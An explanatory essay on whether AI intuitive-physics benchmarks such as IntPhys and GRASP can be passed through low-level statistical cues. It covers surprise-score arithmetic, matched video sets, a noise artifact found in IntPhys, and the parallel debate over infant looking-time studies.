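# Are physical plausibility benchmarks solved by low-level statistical cues?

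## What do intuitive physics tests measure, and how are models scored?

Intuitive physics is the set of everyday expectations people have about objects, such as that an object still exists when it is hidden and that two solid objects cannot pass through each other. Intuitive physics benchmarks are standardized, scored tests of whether an AI system has similar expectations. In a typical trial, a ball rolls behind a screen, and then the screen drops. One version of the video shows the ball still there, while the other shows an empty floor, although the ball had no way out. The system passes if it rates the second video as less plausible than the first. A full benchmark repeats this comparison over hundreds or thousands of videos with different objects, backgrounds and kinds of impossibility.

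The design comes from research on infants, who cannot say what they expect. In this method, called violation of expectation, psychologists show infants a possible event and a matched impossible one, and compare their reactions. In *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985) first showed 21 infants a wooden screen swinging back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until their interest faded. The experimenters then placed a box in the screen's path. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped against it at 120 degrees. In the impossible event, it swung through the full 180 degrees as though the box had gone. The infants looked longer at the impossible event, even though they were already used to the full swing. Another 22 infants saw the same two movements with the box off to one side, out of the screen's way, and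 showed no overall preference. Psychologists still dispute what longer looking shows, and Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, acknowledge that familiarity or perceptual bias can also cause it.

Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2018), in *IntPhys 2019*, adapted the method for machines. Their benchmark, usually called IntPhys, requires a plausibility score for each video, which should be lower when the video contains an impossible event. Any system that can produce such a score can take the test. They compared the benchmark to unit testing in software, where a programmer checks one small component at a time. Passing the object permanence test does not show that a system can use that knowledge.

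### Three test formats

Some benchmarks keep close to the infant experiments and present possible and impossible videos.

- IntPhys: simulated clips that test whether objects persist, keep their shape and move along continuous paths.
- IntPhys 2, by Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025): 1,416 videos in more realistic scenes, some with a moving camera, which also test solidity.
- InfLevel-lab: about 4,000 clips of real objects, on continuity, solidity and gravity.
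- Physical Concepts: 15-frame simulated clips that cover five concepts.

A second format stops before the outcome and requires a prediction. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (Melnik, Schiewer and colleagues, 2023) describes the first three of these formats.

- Physion: will two objects in a three-dimensional scene come into contact?
- ShapeStacks: will a stack of objects stay up?
- PHYRE: where should a red ball go, and how large should it be, so that a green object ends up touching a blue surface?
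- *DominoBench* (2026): given a still image of a chain reaction, what happens to a person in its path?

In the third format the system answers questions about a video in words.

- GRASP, by Jassim, Holubar and colleagues (2023): is the event in this simulated video plausible, yes or no?
- CLEVRER: what happened among these colliding objects, why, what comes next, and what would have happened otherwise?
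- ImplausiBench: multiple-choice questions on 150 pairs of videos, one plausible and one implausible in each, as *PhysMRV* (2026) describes it.

These categories overlap. GRASP's 4,096 physics videos show possible and impossible events like those used in infant studies, so researchers can compute surprise scores on them as well as ask models questions about them. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues, 2026) introduced IntPhys-X, the newest benchmark related to IntPhys, which adds sound. Its basic task is to match a video to the sound of the same event, or a sound to its video.

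### The surprise score, step by step

A model that predicts video does not output a plausibility judgement. Researchers derive one from its errors. If the model's prediction lies far from what happened next, they count the video as surprising, and they call the size of the error a surprise score. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, give a general formula, which in short form reads

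S = d(p(context), target)

Here *context* stands for the encoded early frames, *p* for the part of the model that predicts, *target* for the encoded frames that followed, and *d* for a measure of distance. The procedure runs like this:

1. Cut a window of consecutive frames out of the video, typically 16 or 32, and divide it into context and target. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, used 16 frames at 7.5 frames per second on IntPhys, or about two seconds.
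2. Encode the context. A neural network turns the frames into lists of numbers, called features.
3. Run the predictor, which computes the features that the target frames ought to have.
4. Encode the frames that in fact occurred, and measure the distance. The usual choice is the absolute difference between each predicted number and its observed counterpart, averaged over all of them.
5. Slide the window along by a fixed stride, often two frames, and repeat to the end of the video.
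6. Reduce the window scores to one number for the video, either their mean or their maximum.

Suppose that a window had only four features. The model predicts (0.2, 1.5, 0.4, 0.9) and the encoder returns (0.8, 0.5, 0.7, 0.4). The differences are 0.6, 1.0, 0.3 and 0.5, so the surprise for that window is 2.4 / 4 = 0.60. Now let the ball-and-screen videos have four windows each, with the screen dropping in the third. With invented numbers:

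| Video | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Window 4 | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball still there | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Ball gone | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

Surprise is the same for both videos in the first two windows because the videos are identical up to that point. In the third, it rises in both because a falling screen is hard to predict whatever lies behind it. Only the extra 0.02 has to do with the ball. Real margins are about this small. For object permanence on IntPhys, Garrido and colleagues report mean surprises of 0.57 for impossible videos and 0.56 for possible ones.

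Averaging a model's prediction error over a whole video can hide a brief violation, because errors in uneventful frames and other parts of the picture can outweigh it. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) gives an example from Physical Concepts, a pair in which the impossible video had the higher error, by 0.069, in the patches and frames where the violation was visible. Averaged over everything the model predicted, the difference was −0.017, which counts as a wrong answer. Taking the maximum avoids this problem, but it picks out the worst-predicted moment whatever the cause, and an ordinary event such as an object entering from the side also produces a spike. To filter out such spikes on IntPhys, Garrido and colleagues predicted from each starting frame with several context lengths and kept the lowest surprise.

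On the other benchmarks, Garrido and colleagues chose the context length that gave the best accuracy for each physical property. They did this for every model, so their figures show what a model can reach under favourable settings. Using one fixed length throughout lowered the scores of their main model, V-JEPA, only a little.

### Pairs and single videos

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the impossible video gets the higher surprise score. Guessing yields 50 per cent. Only the order within the pair counts, so scores of 0.57 for the impossible video and 0.56 for the possible one count the same as 0.90 and 0.10.

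Single-video accuracy is the share of videos judged correctly without a paired video for comparison. Computing it from surprise scores requires a threshold, with videos above it classified as impossible and those below it as possible. A possible video above the threshold is a false alarm, and an impossible video below it is a missed violation.

The single-video task is harder because some scenes are less predictable than others, even when nothing impossible happens. For example, the possible and impossible versions might score 0.54 and 0.55 for a plain scene, and 0.58 and 0.59 for a cluttered one. Pairwise accuracy is perfect, but no threshold sorts all four videos correctly because the possible cluttered video scores higher than the impossible plain one. Comparing matched pairs avoids this problem because both videos in a pair have the same clutter.

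Real scores show the same pattern. In Garrido and colleagues' object permanence results, when they used the mean, the impossible video in a pair scored 0.008 higher on average than the possible one, but the standard deviation among the possible videos was 0.016, twice that difference. With the maximum, the gap between the two groups grew to about 0.03, and the standard deviation among the possible videos was 0.024. They therefore recommend the mean for pairs and the maximum for single videos.

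Riochet and colleagues built both kinds of comparison into IntPhys. Their relative error checks whether the possible videos in a matched set score as more plausible than the impossible ones. Their absolute error pools all the scenes and, in effect, measures how often a randomly drawn impossible video scores as more plausible than a randomly drawn possible one, so it doesn't require a threshold. The distinction also applies to models that give ratings in words or digits. *PhysVista* (2026) has models rate single videos from 1 to 5 and also pick the more plausible of two, and notes that the second task depends less on how a model uses the scale.

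A high pairwise score is thus a weaker result than a high single-video score. Garrido and colleagues call the single-video task closer to reality, which seems right because a robot that sees a ball vanish can't compare that with a second recording in which the ball remains.

### Three families of models

VideoMAEv2, the usual example of a pixel prediction model, learns by filling in the pixels of hidden patches of video. At test time, researchers measure how far its predicted pixels are from the real ones. This target is easy to understand, but an error on a patch of wallpaper counts as much as an error on the ball. Riochet and colleagues noted early on that a model might predict the positions of objects well but their colour or texture badly. They therefore compare errors between matched videos rather than treating the raw error as a measure of physical knowledge.

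Latent prediction models predict a learned summary of the coming frames instead of their pixels. V-JEPA, from Meta, has an encoder that turns video into features and a predictor that fills in the features of hidden regions. A second encoder, whose weights are a running average of the first one's, supplies the targets. Because the encoder and predictor learn together, the encoder can drop unpredictable detail, such as the flicker of leaves, and keep what is regular. V-JEPA is trained to fill in large hidden blocks of ordinary internet video, and the researchers then use the same network, without further training, to predict future frames from past ones. It reached 98 per cent pairwise accuracy on IntPhys, a result that started much of the current debate. Cosmos, a related model, predicts in the compressed code of an autoencoder, a network that learns to shrink images and restore them. *LeWorldModel*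 (2026), another related model, predicts features from past frames and an agent's actions, and its tests compare the surprise when an object jumps to a random place with the surprise when it changes colour. Each model learns its own features, so an error of 0.57 in one can't be compared with the same error in another, and Hristov and colleagues compare error sizes only within a model.

Video-language models join a vision encoder to a large language model to answer questions about videos in text. Most do not predict frames, so there is no prediction error to measure, and researchers instead ask them directly about physical plausibility. The GRASP prompt states that the video comes from a simulator, names something to attend to, such as the path of the ball, and requires a yes or no answer. Garrido and colleagues showed two videos and asked which one broke the laws of physics, shuffling the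 order in case a model favoured the first. They marked "both are plausible" as an error, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, gave such answers 10 to 15 per cent of the time.

Prompt wording, the number of frames and run-to-run variation all affect such results. Bordes and colleagues tried several prompts, ran each at least twice and reported the best accuracy, which favours the models. Always answering "possible" can also distort a model's score, because the model then gets every possible video right. *PhysMRV* therefore reports balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on possible and on impossible videos, so a model that always answers "possible" scores 50 per cent.

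### What could lie behind a correct answer

*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) states the assumption behind the surprise score, which is that a model whose predictions capture real physical principles should have lower surprise on plausible videos than on implausible ones. Interpreting test results requires the reverse inference, that a model with lower surprise on plausible videos captures those principles. This inference is safe only if nothing else lowers the surprise. Hristov and colleagues object that the score measures how hard a video is to predict in the model's own features. A high value may come from an impossible event, but also from appearance, motion, a static picture or ordinary model error.

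In the ball-and-screen trial, a model that keeps track of the hidden ball will predict a ball and make a large error on the bare floor. Another model may make the same error with no record of this particular ball, because it has learned from millions of clips to predict that whatever goes behind something comes out again. A third may make larger errors on textured floorboards than on a smooth ball, and would do so even in a video where nothing had disappeared. The phrasing of the question may also influence a video-language model's answer.

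The final score also does not distinguish one kind of system from another. On the IntPhys-X tasks that give no worked examples, Villar-Corrales and colleagues measured 65.5 per cent for JEP-AV, their own latent prediction model, and 65.3 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model from Google that answers in text. A model could reach the same score by keeping track of objects, by knowing how things usually move, or by reacting to pixels or words, so the score alone does not show which of these the benchmarks reward.

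## What separates a low-level cue from physical understanding?

A low-level cue is a property of pixels, motion or appearance that a system can compute without representing objects and their interactions. Such cues often lead to right answers because ordinary physics produces them. Solid objects persist, so things rarely vanish between video frames. Unsupported objects fall, so downward motion is common. A system that has learned only these regularities will do well on many plausibility tests, and its errors will show up only in scenes where the regularities and the physics give different answers.

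### Six cues

- Single-frame appearance: one still picture is enough. If the impossible videos in a benchmark tend to end on an empty floor and the possible ones on a floor with a ball, a system can sort them without processing any motion.
- Abrupt change between frames: when a ball vanishes in full view, subtracting one frame from the next leaves a ball-shaped difference. Switching on a lamp also produces a large difference, and there is nothing impossible about that.
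- Typical speed and direction of motion: a system may react to anything that moves unusually fast, or upwards, whatever is pushing it.
- The identity of a familiar trajectory: here the cue is the whole path, as when a system predicts that a ball will come out from behind a screen only because balls usually do.
- General difficulty of prediction: gravel, leaves and crowded scenes raise a model's prediction error even if every object in them behaves normally.
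- Wording of the question: "Why does the ball stop in mid-air?" already tells a language model that the ball stopped and that the stop needs explaining.

Wording belongs on the list because it can serve as a shortcut, a strategy that gives right answers for a reason other than the ability under test. It isn't strictly a low-level cue, since it isn't in the video.

Current video models can compute some of these cues with little processing. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido et al., 2026) used synthetic videos of a single moving ball to test which properties of its motion could be recovered from each layer of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2. Speed could be recovered from the earliest layers, but direction only from about a third of the way through the network. A model could therefore detect an unusual speed before it has computed the object's direction.

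Difficulty of prediction is the hardest of the six to notice, because it can produce a correct score from the wrong part of the picture. Xu and Cai found such a case in the Physical Concepts benchmark. The model was scored as correct because its error, averaged over the whole prediction, was about 0.0007 higher for the impossible video than for the possible one. In the patches where the violation was visible, however, its error was 0.032 lower for the impossible video.

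### A working criterion

A system can use causal structure instead of a cue. Causal structure means the relations that determine an outcome, such as whether a solid support lies under a falling ball. A workable criterion is that a system uses causal structure if its judgement changes when the cause changes but the trajectory stays the same, and does not change when only appearance changes.

In all four videos below, a ball falls along the same path and stops suddenly a metre above the floor. Only the surroundings or the colours differ. The last two columns show how two imaginary systems that rely on cues would judge each video.

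| Video | Correct judgement | System that uses only the ball's path | System that checks only for a shelf in the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf under the ball | Possible | Impossible | Possible |
| No shelf | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Shelf to one side | Impossible | Impossible | Possible |
| Shelf under the ball, everything repainted | Possible | Impossible | Possible |

The system that uses only the path gives the same answer throughout, so it fails the first half of the criterion. The shelf detector is harder to identify because it answers correctly when the shelf is removed or repainted. It fails only when the shelf is still in the picture but no longer under the ball. Removing a cause always changes some pixels, so a good test also needs a video with the same objects arranged so that they have no causal effect. Researchers have started to test video models this way,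 by varying the support under a fixed trajectory.

Teleportation, a common violation in AI benchmarks, is a poor way to separate physical understanding from low-level cues. When an object disappears from one place and appears in another, it breaks both object continuity and ordinary motion statistics. For example, a ball that has been moving 5 pixels per frame suddenly moves 80. *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models* (Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod, 2026) raises this objection to earlier claims about V-JEPA. A high surprise score on a teleporting ball doesn't show that a model represents persisting objects, because we would expect the same score from a model that has learned only how far things tend to move between frames.

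A test can separate a low-level cue from physical understanding by comparing two videos in which the ball's visible motion is identical. In the first, a ball goes behind a screen on the left and comes out from behind a screen on the right without crossing the gap between them. In the second, one wide screen covers the gap, so the ball could have crossed behind it. A system that reacts to the jump in position should rate both videos as equally implausible.

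Hu and colleagues tried to separate the two another way, by flipping videos from GRASP and IntPhys left to right, flipping them upside down, or playing them backwards. A left-right flip leaves the physics intact, while the other two changes make events that involve gravity or momentum implausible. On GRASP, V-JEPA's surprise rose for the upside-down and backward videos but not for the mirrored ones, as physical understanding would predict. On IntPhys it did the opposite. A low-level cue could still explain part of the GRASP result. Hu and colleagues describe all three changes as preserving motion statistics, which is true of speed, but turning a video upside down makes falling objects rise, and a model could react to that merely because upward motion is rarer.

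### The dispute over infants

Developmental psychologists had this argument decades earlier, about the 1985 drawbridge experiment. In the habituation phase, infants watched a screen make a full swing until they lost interest. Baillargeon and colleagues reasoned that infants with no grasp of hidden objects would then ignore a box placed behind the screen and look longer at a shorter, 120-degree swing, because it was new. Instead, the infants looked longer at the full swing, which the box should have blocked, on all three pairs of test trials.

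The control experiment comes close to meeting the first half of the criterion, because it keeps the screen's movements but places the box to one side, out of the screen's path. Control infants showed no overall preference, but those who saw the 180-degree swing first looked longer at it, though only on the first pair of trials. In *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, Baillargeon (1987) repeated the experiment with younger infants and used no box in the control condition.

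Critics proposed that the infants were reacting to what they saw and not to whether it was possible. Infants usually prefer new things, but they prefer familiar ones while they are still taking them in. In an experiment by Rose and colleagues (1982), which Margoni and colleagues describe, infants aged three and a half months preferred a familiar object after 10 seconds of exposure and a new one after 30. If the drawbridge infants were still taking in the 180-degree swing, they would look longer at it whether or not a box was in the way. Rivera, Wakeley and Langer (1999) suggested a simpler explanation, that infants like to watch more movement. They showed infants the two swings without habituation, and the infants preferred the longer one.

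Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, turned the familiarity explanation into a model. Looking time starts from a general level L. A change in the screen's swing since habituation adds an amount CS, and no change subtracts it. A change in whether the block (their version of the box) is present does the same with an amount CB. An impossible event adds P, and a possible one subtracts it. After habituation to the bare 180-degree swing, the model predicts

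impossible event: L − CS + CB + P

possible event: L + CS + CB − P

The difference between the two is 2P − 2CS. Longer looking at the impossible event could therefore mean either that P is positive, so infants notice impossibility, or that CS is negative, so they prefer the familiar swing. The main 1985 experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, so the interpretation depends entirely on the control, where P drops out.

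To estimate the two quantities separately, Bogartz and colleagues habituated 36 infants, 12 to each of three events: the bare full swing, the swing that stopped at the block, and the swing that seemed to go through it. They then tested every infant on all three events and on a bare 120-degree swing. Novelty and familiarity explained the looking times well, and adding P barely improved the fit (p = 0.92). Infants habituated to the bare full swing looked at the impossible event for an average of 13.9 seconds and at the possible one for 18.7, the reverse of the 1985 pattern, though the difference was not significant. In a second experiment, with 52 infants, those who had fewer familiarization trials were more likely to prefer the familiar swing.

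Cashon and Cohen (2000), in *Eight-Month-Old Infants' Perception of Possible and Impossible Events*, used a similar design with 48 older infants and computer-animated versions of the events. They also found that the infants' looking followed perceptual novelty, not whether the events were possible.

These experiments also have a weakness. Bogartz and colleagues divided the 12 infants who had seen the bare full swing into seven who preferred the new screen movement and five who preferred the familiar one, and reported that the five reproduced the original result. But they sorted the infants by their looking times on the same test trials. An infant who stared at the impossible event out of surprise would have been placed in the "familiarity" group, because the impossible event contained the familiar swing. The analysis that found no effect of impossibility (p = 0.92) used the same sorting,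 but a second analysis that left out novelty, familiarity and the sorting also found no effect (p = 0.86). Still, because the study's average went in the opposite direction from the 1985 result, it is better evidence that the 1985 result is fragile than evidence of what caused it.

The critics also had to explain the control, in which the box stood in full view beside the screen. Bogartz, Cashon and colleagues (2000) argued in *Reply to Baillargeon, Aslin, and Munakata* that the visible box may have distracted infants from the swing and so hidden a preference for it. They also pointed out a difference in timing. The box was visible for 2 seconds of each 12-second cycle in the impossible event, and for 2 seconds of each 8-second cycle in the possible event. Infants looked for about 25 and 14 seconds respectively, so the box was visible for roughly 4 seconds of their looking time in both events.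 Perhaps they simply watched until they had seen enough of the box. The control could not detect this because the box never went out of sight there. The objection illustrates how changing a cause can also introduce a new cue.

Margoni and colleagues defend the method mostly with experiments that came after the drawbridge. Some of these have no habituation phase, so infants have no recent event to find familiar or new. In one, by Needham and Baillargeon (1993), infants aged four and a half months saw a gloved hand release a box either on a platform or in mid-air beside it. The box stayed where it was in both cases, and the infants looked longer when it hung in the air. The difference disappeared when the hand kept hold of the box. The box is in the same position and equally still whether or not the hand lets go, so this comparison fits the criterion much better than the drawbridge does.

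Another experiment changed what infants knew without changing the test events. Baillargeon and Graber (1987) showed infants a tall rabbit passing behind a screen with a high window but not appearing in the window. The infants looked longer at this than at a short rabbit doing the same. The difference disappeared if they had first seen two tall rabbits, one on each side of the screen, presumably because a second rabbit explains how one could go in on the left and another come out on the right.

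Bogartz, Shinskey and Speaker (1997) offered a perceptual explanation of the basic rabbit result. They suggested that infants follow the rabbit's face and take in only the thin strip of screen at that height. The strip includes part of the window, and so looks new, only for the tall rabbit. Margoni and colleagues reply that this requires infants never to look up at the rest of the screen, even when it is the only thing in front of them. They concede that someone can invent another low-level explanation for almost any result, but argue that most such explanations need implausible assumptions about how infants watch events. This is a fair argument about plausibility, but a control condition is stronger evidence where one is available.

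The two sides report opposite findings about which infants look longer at the impossible event. According to Margoni and colleagues, the youngest infants in Baillargeon's 1987 study looked longer at the impossible event if they had habituated quickly, and equally at both events if they had not habituated. A preference for the familiar predicts the reverse. According to the joint reply, the infants in Cashon and Cohen's data who had not habituated were the ones who tended to look longer at the impossible event. The ages and displays differed, so neither result refutes the other.

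*Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) combines 76 studies with 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. On average, infants looked 2.1 seconds longer at an unexpected event than at an expected one, and 1.7 seconds longer at the expected event, which was visually new, than at the last habituation trial. Neither difference was clearly larger, but they varied with different factors. Stronger habituation was associated with a larger response to visual novelty but not with the response to unexpected events. The response to unexpected events was smaller in studies of older infants, while the response to visual novelty did not depend on age. If infants looked longer at impossible events only because of visual novelty, the same factors should have predicted both responses.

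That is the best evidence that infants respond to more than appearance, though it has limits. The 76 studies cover expectations about people and other agents as well as objects. One of two checks suggested that studies with weak or negative results may be missing from the literature. The pooled result also can't show which factor explains any single experiment, including the drawbridge experiment.

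Other measures of surprise haven't settled the matter either. Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, compared six-month-olds' looking time with their social looking (looking to another person when something odd happens). Looking time increased for both violations and novelty, but social looking increased only for violations. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm* used pupil size to test whether infants represent hidden objects, and 18-month-olds passed but 10-month-olds did not. Paulus (2022) thinks psychologists should stop using the violation-of-expectation method. That seems too strong given the pooled results, but the drawbridge experiment alone no longer supports the conclusion that five-month-olds understand hidden objects.

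A video model's surprise score is ambiguous in the same way as an infant's looking time. But a frozen model can process thousands of variations of one scene, whereas an infant gets tired after a few trials, so researchers who test models have less excuse for leaving out a control.

### Is a heuristic always a shortcut?

Human judgement doesn't fit clearly on either side of the criterion's division between causal structure and cues. Joseph and colleagues summarize a long debate in cognitive science over whether people use something like a mental physics engine, which runs a rough simulation of the scene forward, or rely on heuristics, rules of thumb that each cover one kind of situation. Several reviews place people somewhere between the two.

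Collisions are the standard hard case. Gilden and Proffitt (1989), in *Understanding Collision Dynamics*, concluded that people judge which of two colliding balls is heavier by simple rules. The ball that moves faster afterwards is the lighter one, and a ball that bounces back is lighter than the ball it hit. How good these rules are is a matter of mechanics. Let ball A, with mass m_A, roll at speed u straight into a stationary ball B, with mass m_B, and let no energy be lost. Afterwards their velocities are

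v_A = u (m_A − m_B) / (m_A + m_B)

v_B = 2u m_A / (m_A + m_B)

A negative v_A means that A bounces back. This happens exactly when A is the lighter ball, so the bounce rule is never wrong in this kind of collision. The speed rule fails whenever B is heavier than A but less than three times as heavy. If B has twice the mass of A, then A bounces back at a third of its original speed and B moves off at two thirds. B is faster, so someone using the speed rule would wrongly conclude that it is lighter.

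One answer is that such rules are shortcuts even in people. Someone who applies the speed rule looks at two speeds without working out how mass and motion are related. The rule gives the right answer for a wide range of collisions, so a test limited to those collisions will overrate the person's understanding, just as it would a model's. There is also evidence that people don't always judge physical scenes by simulating them. In *Broken Physics*, Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues (2020) showed people videos of physical scenes and found that they rated two events happening together as more likely than one of those events alone. A simulator that runs a scene forward many times and counts the outcomes could not make this mistake, because every run that includes both events also includes each one.

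The opposite answer is that a heuristic can be a less detailed way of understanding physics. *Reconciling Intuitive Physics and Newtonian Mechanics for Colliding Objects* (Sanborn, Mansinghka and Griffiths, 2013) showed that many of the errors in mass judgements follow if people apply the correct laws to speeds they see imprecisely. An apparently crude rule could then be sound reasoning from noisy evidence. The bounce rule also follows from the mechanics, so it would be odd to call it a mere cue because it uses only visible motion.

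The criterion also has a gap for mass judgements. Momentum is conserved in a collision, which gives m_B / m_A = (u − v_A) / v_B. The velocities fix the mass ratio, so nobody can change the ratio while keeping the trajectories the same, and the first half of the criterion cannot be applied. A system that computes the ratio from motion gets the right answer by a valid method.

It becomes usable again when something other than the motion indicates the mass. Margoni and colleagues describe an experiment by Kotovsky and Baillargeon (1994) with 11-month-old infants who had handled three cylinders of different sizes and weights. The infants first saw the medium cylinder roll down a ramp and knock a toy bug halfway along a track. Then they saw either the small or the large cylinder knock the bug all the way to the end, and they looked longer if it was the small one. When the medium cylinder had already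 knocked the bug to the end, they looked equally long at both. The difference therefore can't be explained by the bug's final path, which was always the same, or by a preference for looking at a small cylinder. But the infants could have responded this way without simulating anything, by using the rule that a bigger cylinder pushes the bug further.

That rule is a heuristic, and it passes because its input is the cause, so its answer changes when the cause does. The speed rule instead uses an effect that usually, but not always, goes with the cause. Whether a heuristic is a shortcut therefore depends on what it responds to and what the test is supposed to measure, much more than on how simple it is. The speed rule is a shortcut for a benchmark that claims to measure judgements of mass, and including collisions in which the struck ball is between one and three times as heavy as the ball that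 hits it would reveal it.

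## What does matching possible and impossible videos rule out?

The designers of IntPhys tried to remove single-frame cues by building the possible and impossible videos out of the same frames. In the object permanence test, a scene begins with one or two objects on the floor. A screen rises until it covers them completely, then drops again to show one or two objects. Combining the two beginnings with the two endings gives four videos, which form a matched set:

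| | Ends with one object | Ends with two objects |
|---|---|---|
| Begins with one object | 1→1, possible | 1→2, impossible |
| Begins with two objects | 2→1, impossible | 2→2, possible |

Each beginning appears in one possible and one impossible video, and so does each ending. Together, the two possible videos therefore contain the same frames as the two impossible ones.

Riochet and colleagues made matched sets of possible and impossible videos for object permanence, shape constancy and continuity. Each property has 18 kinds of scene, which vary by whether the change happens in plain view or behind a screen, whether there are one, two or three objects, and whether the objects stay still, move with one violation or move with two. Each kind has 200 videos with random shapes, textures, paths and camera positions, for a total of 3,600 videos per property.

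The two IntPhys error rates have simple formulas. Let P be the plausibility that a model gives a video, and N the number of matched sets. The relative error, which compares videos within each set, is

L_R = (1/N) Σ 1[P(possible 1) + P(possible 2) < P(impossible 1) + P(impossible 2)]

The sum runs over all sets, and 1[…] is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The absolute error, which pools all the sets, is

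L_A = 1 − AUC

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the share of comparisons between a possible and an impossible video in which the possible one scores higher. Guessing gives a relative error and an absolute error of about 0.5. Suppose there is only one set, in which the possible videos score 0.9 and 0.7 and the impossible ones score 0.8 and 0.4. The possible videos have the higher total, 1.6 against 1.2, so the relative error is 0. Of the four comparisons, only 0.7 against 0.8 is wrong, so the absolute error is 0.25.

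The relative formula as printed does not count a tie as an error, so a model that gave every video the same score would appear perfect. Counting a tie as half an error, as AUC does, avoids this.

### Why single-frame cues cancel out

Suppose that a system judges the beginning and the ending separately and adds the two values. Let b1 and b2 be its surprise at the beginnings with one and two objects, and e1 and e2 its surprise at the endings. The totals are then

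possible videos: (b1 + e1) + (b2 + e2)

impossible videos: (b1 + e2) + (b2 + e1)

The two sides are equal whatever the four values are. The system may give lower scores to empty floors, crowded scenes or the colour red, but this changes both sides by the same amount. The same is true of a system that averages frame-by-frame scores over the video, so single-frame appearance can't help it. Nor does it help with individual pairs. Comparing 1→1 with 1→2 means comparing e1 with e2, and comparing 2→2 with 2→1 means comparing the same two values in reverse, so a system that gets one pair right gets the other wrong.

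Results from untrained networks suggest that the matching works in practice. Garrido and colleagues ran 20 randomly initialized versions of V-JEPA on IntPhys, and their pairwise accuracy averaged between 51 and 52 per cent on each of the three properties. But untrained networks averaged 58 per cent on GRASP's support videos. Garrido and colleagues suspect that such networks pick up spurious features in GRASP, which was designed for judging single videos.

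To do better than chance on a matched set with an averaged score, a system must respond to the combination of a video's beginning and ending. Applying the rule that objects persist is one of several ways to do this.

### Jumps in plain view

If the change happens in plain view, one object becomes two between consecutive frames of the impossible video. Both frames also occur in the possible videos, but never one right after the other. A system that only measures change between neighbouring frames can therefore find the violation.

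The original IntPhys baselines behaved much like such a system. One was a convolutional network and the other a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes predictions and another tries to tell them from real data. Both take two frames and predict a later one. They predict a map of background, screens and objects, because early versions that predicted pixels failed to produce convincing motion. A short-term version looks 5 frames ahead, or a third of a second, and a long-term version 35 frames, or 2.3 seconds. The convolutional network had these relative errors:

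| Property | Prediction | Change in plain view | Change behind a screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | Short-term | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Object permanence | Long-term | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| Shape constancy | Short-term | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Shape constancy | Long-term | 0.11 | 0.52 |
| Continuity | Short-term | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Continuity | Long-term | 0.32 | 0.51 |

The adversarial network showed the same pattern, with short-term errors of 0.15 and 0.48 on object permanence. Pooling the scenes made the task harder. For objects in plain view, the short-term convolutional network had an absolute error of 0.33 on permanence, compared with a relative error of 0.09.

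The continuity result depends heavily on whether the objects were moving. With still objects in plain view, the short-term convolutional network made no relative errors. Its error rate rose to 0.39 for moving objects with one violation and 0.45 with two, so almost all of its success came from the still scenes. A sudden jump stands out more in a scene where little else is changing than among objects that are already moving. This looks more like sensitivity to abrupt change than knowledge of continuous paths, although a network that predicts motion badly would show the same pattern.

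The short-term network fails behind the screen because only 7 frames separate its earliest input from the frame it predicts. The screen usually hides the objects for longer than that, so the network can rarely compare the beginning with the ending. The long-term network's predictions span 40 frames, but this didn't help. Riochet and colleagues write that long-term prediction did better on hidden events, yet the convolutional network's permanence error rose from 0.49 to 0.52 and the adversarial network's stayed at 0.48.

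Hiding the change still leaves a trace of it in the pixels. Villar-Corrales and colleagues found that the impossible IntPhys videos join the start of one rendered video to the end of another, and that the image noise in the two differs by 1 or 2 grey levels out of 255. The noise changes at the join, even when a screen covers the objects. Single-frame cues still cancel, but the change in noise identifies the impossible video.

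To confirm this, Villar-Corrales and colleagues built a detector that ignores the objects. It finds the first frame where the two videos of a pair differ and picks the video whose static background changes more at that point. Their corrected version, IntPhys v1.1, keeps the same 6,480 pairs and changes only pixels. The original baselines evidently didn't exploit the noise, perhaps because they predicted coarse maps of objects.

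### When the maximum replaces the average

The cancellation argument requires adding or averaging. Riochet and colleagues do not discuss what happens when a video's score is its single most surprising frame, but the arithmetic is easy to work out. Imagine a system that assigns a surprise of 3 to any frame with two objects and 1 to any frame with one, with no memory of earlier frames. If the beginning and the ending are equally long, it scores the four videos as follows:

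| Video | Average surprise | Maximum surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 1→1, possible | 1 | 1 |
| 2→2, possible | 3 | 3 |
| 1→2, impossible | 2 | 3 |
| 2→1, impossible | 2 | 3 |
| Total, possible | 4 | 4 |
| Total, impossible | 4 | 6 |

Scoring each video by the average surprise of its frames gives the possible and impossible videos equal totals, but scoring by the maximum gives the impossible videos a higher total, so a system that ignores time passes the test. Both impossible videos contain frames with one object and frames with two, so each includes the more surprising kind, whichever that is, while only one of the possible videos does. If two objects are more surprising than one, the system ranks 1→1 against 1→2 correctly and ties on 2→2 against 2→1, which gives 75 per cent accuracy if a tie counts as half.

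This gap matters because researchers do use maximum surprise on IntPhys. The original baselines scored each video by its least plausible frame, which is equivalent, and Garrido and colleagues used the maximum when they compared V-JEPA with people on the IntPhys test videos.

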